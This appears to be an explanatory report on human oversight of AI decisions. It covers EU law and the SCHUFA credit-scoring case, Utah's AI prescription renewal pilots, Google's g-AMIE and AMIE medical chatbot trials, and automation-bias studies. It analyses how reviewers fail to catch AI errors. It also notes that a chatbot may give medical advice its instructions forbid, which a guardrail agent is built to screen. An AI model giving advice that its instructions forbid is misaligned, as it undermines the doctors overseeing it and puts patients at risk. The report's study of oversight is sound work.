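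Because of the word "solely", companies could try to avoid the rule by having a person sign whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities responded with guidelines requiring that human involvement be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related problem in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the agency explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

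The court read "decision" broadly, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan to an applicant with a poor score, so the score had a significant effect on the applicant. The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the applicant would not have the same rights against the agency, even though the agency could explain the score and the bank could not.

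The judgment makes it harder to disguise an automated decision by having someone else sign it. If a bank refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants whose scores fall below a certain level, the score very likely counts as the decision. If it refuses 600 after looking at their income and savings, it is less clear whether the score counts, because the court did not say how heavily the bank must rely on it. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a clerk is careless, because a careful clerk will usually agree with an accurate score.

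This test resembles the fourth American criterion, which also depends on how much a professional relies on the machine. But the FDA considers what a product's maker intends, while the European court looked at what banks did with the score. The European test is better at detecting when people approve outputs without really reviewing them. However, a company may not know whether its product passes until customers have used it for some time, and the result may differ between customers.

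### Green's objection to oversight policies

All these rules assume that a person with enough information and authority can supervise an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies, including Article 22, and concluded that this assumption is mostly false. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, others specify that officials may override the algorithm, and others require meaningful human involvement.

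Green's first objection is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often replace a good recommendation with a worse one. Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning don't reliably help. His second objection is that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame that official.

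The second objection is more original, and it applies even when reviewers catch many errors. Suppose an algorithm wrongly accuses 500 of 10,000 benefit claimants of fraud, and caseworkers catch 60% of the errors. The review spares 300 people, but 200 still face false accusations. If the agency would not have used the algorithm without human review, then the policy of requiring review, though meant to protect claimants, led to all 200 false accusations.

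Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. In the benefits example, the agency might have to test caseworkers on claims with known answers, including some the algorithm got wrong, and publish how many errors the caseworkers caught.

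One reply is that reviewers have uses besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several, such as slowing a process down, treating the affected person with dignity and giving them someone to hold responsible. A claimant may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the program. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify counting human review as a safety measure. Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to be clear about which job they give the human.

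Defenders of the newer laws can also argue that these laws require more than a person's sign-off. Article 14 covers the system's design as well as the person overseeing it, and Article 26 requires overseers to have training and authority. These provisions address complaints about overseers who lack power or information. They don't fully answer Green's objection, because neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

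The remedy also has limits. It applies only to government agencies, so it would not cover SCHUFA or a private hospital. Public approval can also make a bad system look legitimate, particularly if few people read the evidence. A catch rate measured in a test may be too high, since caseworkers who know they are in a trial will probably pay more attention than usual. Still, the demand for evidence before adoption is the most useful part of the proposal, and a legislature could require that evidence without the public vote.

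### Utah's route away from sign-off

Utah is testing whether some prescriptions can be renewed without a doctor's approval. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agree to suspend particular rules for a company while the company tests a product. Under such an agreement, Doctronic began using an AI chatbot in January 2026 to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The chatbot can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

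The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of Doctronic's AI prescription renewal trial. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the prescription goes out and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. Utah has therefore created a legal way to renew prescriptions without prior sign-off, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the trial was still in its first phase after seven months.

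In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The department refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every decision. That reason was fair for the first phase, but it does not support the other two.

Fierce Healthcare also reported results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the first doctor therefore questioned about 65 recommendations, neither doctor approved 22, and doctors received 87 referrals they considered too cautious.

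The doctors evidently did not approve every renewal, but they worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. A renewal also counted as appropriate in the 97% figure if either doctor accepted it, whereas the EU's rule for biometric matches requires both reviewers to agree. Utah's AI office has begun an independent review.

A second company, Legion, has a similar agreement for psychiatric drugs, with explicit targets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's AI to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which a doctor must review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which doctors review afterwards. After that, doctors check random samples each month. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have been below these targets.

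Agreement between doctors and an AI is a poor measure of safety unless the doctors are paying attention. Suppose 3% of the AI's recommendations are dangerous. A doctor who spots them all agrees with the AI 97% of the time, so the system fails Legion's first test, as it should, but it would pass if the doctor approved everything. In the SCHUFA case, near-total agreement between the banks and the score was a sign that the machine was making the decision, whereas Utah treats such agreement as a reason to let the AI decide. The state could check whether doctors are paying attention by including some renewals it knows to be wrong and counting how many they stop.

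The first test is also too short to reveal rare dangers. If one renewal in 500 is seriously harmful, there is about a 61% chance that 250 requests will include none.

Supporters of the trial can point out that ordinary prescribing is less careful than the rules suggest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that doctors often approve repeat prescriptions from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. It also cites an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medication as prescribed. The trial should therefore be compared with a hurried doctor or with no refill. But the office admits that missing medical records matter most in long-term illness, which the trial targets. For example, a pharmacy's refill history doesn't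 show that a patient's kidneys have started to fail.

The memorandum proposes tighter rules for the riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned surgery, and a patient who gave any worrying answer would be sent to a doctor. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the state had done so by July.

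Liability matters more when no doctor signs off on a decision. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Without those changes, patients could lose both the doctor's check and much of their chance of compensation.

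Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the state had continued to expand the experiment, reaching four pilots by October. All of them depend on Utah's power to waive its own rules, which doesn't extend to federal law. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts told Perrone that Doctronic had crossed into the FDA's jurisdiction, and the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. Under the FDA's criteria, software that advises patients directly is a device. The agency has said it has not authorised any AI chatbot, but it has signalled that it intends to take a hands-off approach.

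## Google's g-AMIE: a medical AI whose advice needs a doctor's approval

Google's researchers have designed a medical chatbot that can't give advice without a doctor's approval, whereas Utah's trial phases out the doctor's approval of each prescription in stages. The system, g-AMIE (guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), interviews a patient by text and drafts a message with a probable diagnosis and next steps. The patient receives the message only if a doctor approves it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE on actors playing patients and measured whether the doctors' edits improved its advice.

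g-AMIE isn't strictly non-agentic. It picks questions that will narrow down the possible diagnoses, and it runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose chatbot model. Its safety depends on limits on what it may tell patients and on the doctor who reviews its work.

### An interview without advice

Doctors often oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who treat patients but have less training. In some places a doctor must co-sign the prescriptions, tests and referrals they propose. Vedadi and colleagues extend this rule to all individualised medical advice, which they define as any diagnosis that interprets the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, and any recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a treatment, medicine, lifestyle change, test or referral. So g-AMIE could explain what a stomach ulcer is, but it couldn't tell a patient that she probably has one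 or that she should stop taking ibuprofen.

One program, the dialogue agent, interviews the patient. It takes a general history, asks questions to help it choose between the most likely diagnoses, then summarises the patient's answers so that the patient can correct them. It has instructions not to give advice, but the researchers didn't consider that enough. When worried patients ask what is wrong with them, a model trained to be helpful may answer despite its instructions.

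A second program, the guardrail agent, therefore screens each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individualised advice, it revises the reply, up to three times. The limit keeps patients from waiting too long, but some advice could remain after the third revision.

Three medical students labelled which of 1,309 turns from 100 earlier conversations contained advice, and their initial agreement was 80%. The researchers built a reference set from the labels of the two students who agreed most, and the guardrail's prompt classified about 96% of those turns correctly. The conversations averaged 13 turns, so if the errors were independent, the guardrail would misjudge at least one turn in about 40% of conversations. Some of these errors would be false alarms, which do little harm, and the guardrail can miss advice only when the dialogue agent gives it.

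After the interview, a third program writes a SOAP note, which follows a standard format that most doctors learn in training. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (the possible diagnoses, with reasons) and plan (tests, treatment and follow-up). The program writes the subjective and objective parts first and bases the assessment and plan on them. It then drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

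The reviewing doctor works on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the interview transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. If the doctor does nothing, the patient gets no advice, so the review is a true authorisation gate. All ten doctors who helped design the screen wanted access to the transcript, which lets a reviewer check the note against what the patient said.

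### Waiting for the doctor

The doctor can review a case at any time after the interview. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan. A doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, so doctors have to be available whenever patients are chatting. g-AMIE avoids this requirement, but its patients have to wait for advice.

In one simulated case, a woman with stomach pain mentioned near the end of the interview that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. g-AMIE replied that this could be significant. When she asked about further tests and whether she might have cancer, it said that it couldn't discuss either and that a doctor would review her case and send instructions by email. The reviewing doctor added a warning to the message that she should go straight to hospital if the vomiting came back before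 her appointment, especially with blood or severe pain.

The approval step worked well here, because the doctor added a warning that the AI had left out. But a real patient would not have received that warning until a doctor opened her case. A rule that withholds all individualised advice can also withhold urgent advice. Designers could make an exception for standard emergency warnings, which are usually safe to give even when they are unnecessary.

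### A trial with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, each with an answer key. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers followed the same rule against giving advice and wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty doctors with a median of 12 years in practice then reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the interview. Independent doctors rated the interviews, the notes and the reviewers' decisions.

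| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that withheld individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages the reviewer approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Cases in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

g-AMIE's lapses were mild. The raters never found that it had "definitely" given individualised advice, but they said so of 15% of the early-career doctors' interviews and 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. By contrast, one early-career doctor told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that he or she would order blood work and that it was important to adjust the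 dose of her medicine, before any reviewer had seen the plan. Only one rater judged each interview, though, and raters often disagree about such cases.

g-AMIE also asked about more warning signs. It covered 64% of those on each case's checklist on average, while neither human group covered more than 52%. A good clinician wouldn't normally ask about all of them.

An automated grader that used the same Gemini model as g-AMIE scored the diagnoses. That could have biased the scores, but the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. Treatment was harder than diagnosis for both g-AMIE and the two human groups. g-AMIE's plans included only 38.5% of the steps in the answer keys, slightly more than either group's plans.

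The comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage because nobody had trained them to withhold advice or to conduct consultations by text. Doctors learn to connect each question with a possible diagnosis and to tell patients what they think. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have done better than the early-career doctors because they had more years of experience. In Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, Stutz and Harris (2025) warn against concluding that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians.

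Reviewing a g-AMIE case took doctors about 40% less time than conducting a text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review takes about 12, and in six hours a doctor can handle 30 cases instead of 18. Reviewers asked for a follow-up consultation in 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases. If each follow-up takes another 20 minutes, the average rises to about 13 minutes per case and the time saved falls to about a third. It is unclear how much time the system would save over an ordinary visit, because doctors usually talk to patients instead of typing.

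### What the reviewers changed

The reviewers approved 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, often after making substantial changes. Across all three groups, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read, and they changed the treatment plan most often. They commonly added tests or told patients to seek more urgent care. They also shortened g-AMIE's long notes, sometimes by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses.

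Independent raters judged that these edits improved diagnostic quality in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to hurt, a split at least this uneven between improved and worsened cases would occur about 5% of the time. The same reviewers did better with the human interviewers' work, improving the diagnosis in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and 10 of the cases from nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

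The independent raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in 50% of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. (The paper's appendix lists only one case with too little information, which would be 1.7%.) In the other two groups, the raters considered 40.0% and 28.3% of the decisions appropriate. They judged the overall result poor in only 20% of g-AMIE's cases, so an inappropriate decision was not necessarily a dangerous one.

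The reviewers held back only four messages, although g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 11 cases, so they approved at least seven messages from cases with a wrong leading diagnosis. Some of those messages may still have been safe. In six of the 11 cases the right diagnosis was further down the list, and a message can recommend the right test even if it puts the wrong disease first.

Several things other than poor reviewing could explain the poor results. One is regression towards the mean, since g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better than the other groups' and edits had more room to make them worse. The raters also had the answer keys, which the reviewers didn't. Some reviewers edited the notes for billing or for other clinicians, and the raters may not have valued those changes. For example, removing a long justification can make a note easier to use but lower its score.

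The screen also limited reviewers to sending the message or requesting another consultation. In interviews after the trial, they said they wanted to phone patients, schedule tests or even call an ambulance. They found editing mentally demanding as well. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that training and a more flexible screen would improve the results, which is plausible, but the trial can't show by how much.

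The reviewers did well at the narrower job of checking g-AMIE's notes against the interview. The notes sometimes contained confabulations, or claims that the interview didn't support, about as often as the human interviewers misremembered something. In one case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then listed gallbladder inflammation as less likely because that pain was absent. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such mistakes. Reviewers had the transcript on the same screen, so they could find the mistakes by reading carefully and didn't need to be better than g-AMIE at diagnosis.

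### When the system is better than its reviewer

A reviewer who is worse at diagnosis than the system can still improve its results, but only by overruling it in the right cases. Suppose a system makes the correct diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor working alone does so in 60. If their mistakes are independent, the cases divide up like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
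| **System right** | 48 | 32 |
| **System wrong** | 12 | 8 |

If the doctor always insists on his own diagnosis, the number of correct diagnoses falls from 80 to 60. If he always accepts the system's, it stays at 80 and his review achieves nothing. To do better, he has to overrule the system in many of the 12 cases where only he is right and in few of the 32 where only the system is right. For example, if he overrules it in half of the 12 and a tenth of the 32, he gains six correct diagnoses and loses about three, for a total of nearly 83.

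Only the system is right in 32 cases and only the doctor is right in 12, so the doctor must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overrule the system when he is right as when he is wrong. This gets harder as the system improves. If the system were right in 95 cases, only the system would be right in 38 and only the doctor in 3, so he would have to be almost 13 times as likely to overrule it when he is right as when he is wrong.

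Doctors may not know their own limits well enough to review g-AMIE's advice. Vedadi and colleagues found that the early-career doctors' confidence in their notes didn't predict how complete the raters judged the notes to be. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants were less confident on average, and their confidence matched the ratings better. Reviewers who judge their own mistakes well could be more useful than more skilled reviewers who don't.

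g-AMIE may have been better than its reviewers, but this is less certain than the table of results suggests. Vedadi and colleagues didn't ask the reviewers, who were experienced doctors, to diagnose the patients on their own, and the clinicians whom g-AMIE outperformed were mostly less experienced. But the reviewers' edits hurt more often than they helped, as one would expect if g-AMIE was better.

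Newer versions of the system make the problem more pressing. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE that talks to patients by video, also using simulated cases, 100 in all. Evaluators rated it as good as or better than primary care doctors at taking a history, diagnosing, planning treatment and examining patients on camera. The actors playing the patients preferred the doctors for building rapport, though the researchers had the doctors turn their own cameras off. g-AMIE's model is now several versions old, so a reviewer today would probably face a stronger system.

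Many doctors want to keep the reviewer regardless. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association published a framework in August insisting that doctors remain central to patient care. There are good reasons to keep a reviewer even if doctors are worse at diagnosis. A doctor takes responsibility for the decision and may know things the system doesn't, such as how long the local hospital takes to arrange a scan. Preventing rare disasters could also justify requiring a doctor's approval, even if reviewers' ordinary edits do slightly more harm than good, but 60 cases are too few to show whether reviewers prevent them.

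The trial suggests that designers should give reviewers a more specific task than improving everything. Reviewers corrected false statements and generally improved follow-up recommendations, but they tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse. A clinic could ask its doctors to check the note against the transcript, add missing emergency warnings and decide whether the patient needs an examination. If a doctor disagreed with the diagnosis, the clinic could get a second opinion before changing it. This would slow down disputed cases, but the doctor could still stop any message that seemed dangerous.

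### A live supervisor in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) reports on a related version of AMIE that talked to real patients. Between April and November 2025, adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic could chat with it up to five days before seeing a doctor. Of the 114 who began the study session, 100 finished the conversation and 98 went on to their appointments.

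This version did not have g-AMIE's rule against giving advice. At the end of the interview, it told patients which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, what next steps they might discuss with their doctor. One of seven supervising doctors watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the conversation if there was an immediate concern that someone would be harmed, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

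The supervisors could interrupt, but AMIE didn't need their approval to reply. Live supervision suits a first test with patients because the doctor can correct an error within minutes. But a doctor has to be present for the whole conversation, so it can't save doctors' time the way g-AMIE's delayed review is meant to.

No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but supervisors made remarks to three patients. They asked one about symptoms to rule out an emergency, explained to another when to seek emergency care, and, for the third, corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still in the future. In October 2026, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) announced the study's publication in that journal. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reported that supervisors corrected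 or added to as many as six conversations.

Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging but doesn't rule out a fairly high rate of dangerous conversations. If 3% of such conversations warranted a stop, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The clinic had also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing the system's limits.

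Eight weeks after the appointments, three doctors determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. That diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions in 90% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and first in 56%. The 56% is well below g-AMIE's 81.7% in the simulation, although the patients, AI models and scoring all differed. AMIE couldn't examine the patients or read their records.

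Evaluators who didn't know which answers came from AMIE found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. The comparison doesn't show how well either would have done alone, because the doctors had access to AMIE's interview. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the doctors' own judgement partly determined which diagnoses counted as correct.

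The doctors at the appointments were supposed to have AMIE's transcript and summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to read either. Many doctors didn't return the survey, so the true share could be higher or lower. Doctors missed the files partly because staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. An authorisation gate would have made a doctor open the file before any advice went out, but the doctor could still have approved the advice without reading it.

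In the 44 surveys from doctors who had read the material, doctors rated it helpful in 75% and somewhat harmful in one. In 57%, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did at the appointment. That is useful if AMIE is right, but some supervisors worried that its suggestions could anchor doctors to a wrong diagnosis. Google researchers Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in their account of the study, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that it can't show whether AMIE improves on ordinary care because it had no control group. Neither this study nor the g-AMIE trial included planted errors for doctors to find, so neither measured how often doctors catch them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded both.

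Brodeur and colleagues also found that AMIE became more confident as each conversation went on, but that its confidence was not associated with whether its diagnosis was correct. A reviewer with limited time therefore couldn't rely on this confidence to choose which cases to read most carefully.

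## Trials that give doctors wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure how well doctors catch an AI system's mistakes by planting errors in its advice and counting how many the doctors follow. Google's AMIE studies didn't do this, but other teams have. In an experiment on mammograms, inexperienced radiologists gave the wrong rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In a trial on lung tissue, wrong AI predictions caused errors in only 0.2% of the pathologists' readings. The lung figure is lower largely because it is a share of all readings, and the AI was right in nearly all of them.

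### Pilots and false fire warnings

Research on automation bias began in aviation, as computers took over more of the work of flying. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft in flight scenarios where they could wrongly trust the automation.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, but virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine. Some may have done so out of caution, since a large aircraft can usually keep flying with one engine off and a real fire could destroy it.

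Participants in a laboratory study didn't have that excuse. In a report for NASA called *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't.

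Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught only about 35%. Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the unaided group. Most of the medical studies have also found that the aid improves average performance but causes mistakes that people rarely make without it.

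The students who used the aid guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, but it was right 94% of the time. So too much trust in the aid doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the earlier experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A student who is busy with the joystick, and has seen the aid work many times, looks at the gauges less often. If the aid then fails to report an event, the student misses it. If the aid gives a wrong instruction, the student either doesn't look at the gauge that contradicts it or looks without taking the reading in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent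 it.

The explanation fits Skitka's students well, because the joystick needed constant attention. It fits the medical trials less well, because the doctors usually had one case to consider and nothing else to do, and many of them still followed wrong advice.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known medical experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of the field by Sánchez (2026), describes it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

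| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the drop in accuracy is relative to their ratings after a correct suggestion, which probably helped them, so it overstates how much less accurate they were than they would have been alone.

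Sánchez points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that real systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. But people tend to check a reliable system less, so a real product might mislead them more often when it fails.

Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, with and without software that sometimes raised false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when they could see the alarm. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. These figures rest on 30 readings per group. Still, an expert can look at the spot a false aneurysm alarm marks and dismiss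 the alarm, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category doesn't direct the reader to any particular spot.

AI can also mislead readers by missing something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An authorisation gate can't stop these omission errors. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, which lends some support to the attention theory, though the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors.

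### Trained doctors and planted ChatGPT errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences tested whether doctors who had studied AI would do better. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers.

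Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the doctors got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should have been able to spot them.

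Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of about 18 points.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the registered plan compares scores over all six cases and only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors had no effect on the other participants, the difference among those who consulted it would be roughly 40 points.

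The scores don't measure how often doctors caught ChatGPT's errors. Under the trial's plan, *Trust or Verify* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), doctors earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, choosing the best one and proposing sensible next steps. A doctor who rejected ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis but copied the wrong test it suggested would lose only some of the points.

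The trial also can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group. Untrained doctors might have done much worse or the same. But a large problem remained after 20 hours of training.

### Wrong advice from machines and from people

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information has this effect. A doctor who reads a misleading note from a colleague may also reach the wrong diagnosis, but nobody would call that automation bias. The Lahore trial can't rule out their explanation, because both groups had advice from ChatGPT.

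A third group would settle this if its members read the same wrong recommendations but believed that a human colleague had written them. A fourth group with no advice would show how much of the 14 points is harm from wrong advice and how much is the loss of good advice, since the comparison group had ChatGPT's help on every case.

Suppose the four groups scored as follows:

| Advice | Score |
|---|---|
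| Unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT | 85% |
| No advice | 79% |
| Planted errors, labelled as a colleague's | 74% |
| Planted errors, labelled as ChatGPT's | 71% |

The two ChatGPT groups differ by 14 points. In this invented example, six of those points come from missing out on good advice and five from reading wrong information. The other three come from believing that a machine wrote that information, and only those three would count as automation bias.

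Sánchez describes an experiment that made part of this comparison. Doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and the advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are therefore probably right that much of the effect isn't specific to machines.

This makes little difference to patients, because a doctor who approves a wrong treatment does the same harm whether an AI or a person suggested it. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because warning doctors about dangers specific to AI may achieve less than giving them practice at checking advice from any source. An AI system can also spread a mistake further than a colleague can, since many hospitals may use the same model.

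### Why some studies find much smaller effects

Two studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, reported far lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers planted none of these errors.

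Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for a type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. So on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

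*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, with a four-week break in between. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% with AI. Pathologists who had been right on their own adopted the AI's wrong answer in only 12 (0.2%) of the 5,264 readings with AI.

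But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, the equivalent of 15 cases read by all eight pathologists. The pathologist's final answer matched the AI's mistake in 93 of the 120 and was correct in 26, or 22%. That is close to the rate at which the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught the AI's mistakes.

The rate of automation bias depends heavily on how it is defined. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study of trainee radiologists, counts automation bias whenever the trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. By that definition, the rate in the lung trial was 77.5%.

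| Study | How often the AI was wrong | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 test cases | Wrong ratings, as a share of wrong suggestions | 55–80% |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% of readings | Answers matching the AI's error, as a share of wrong predictions | 77.5% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half the images | Right answers turned wrong, as a share of all assessments | 7% |
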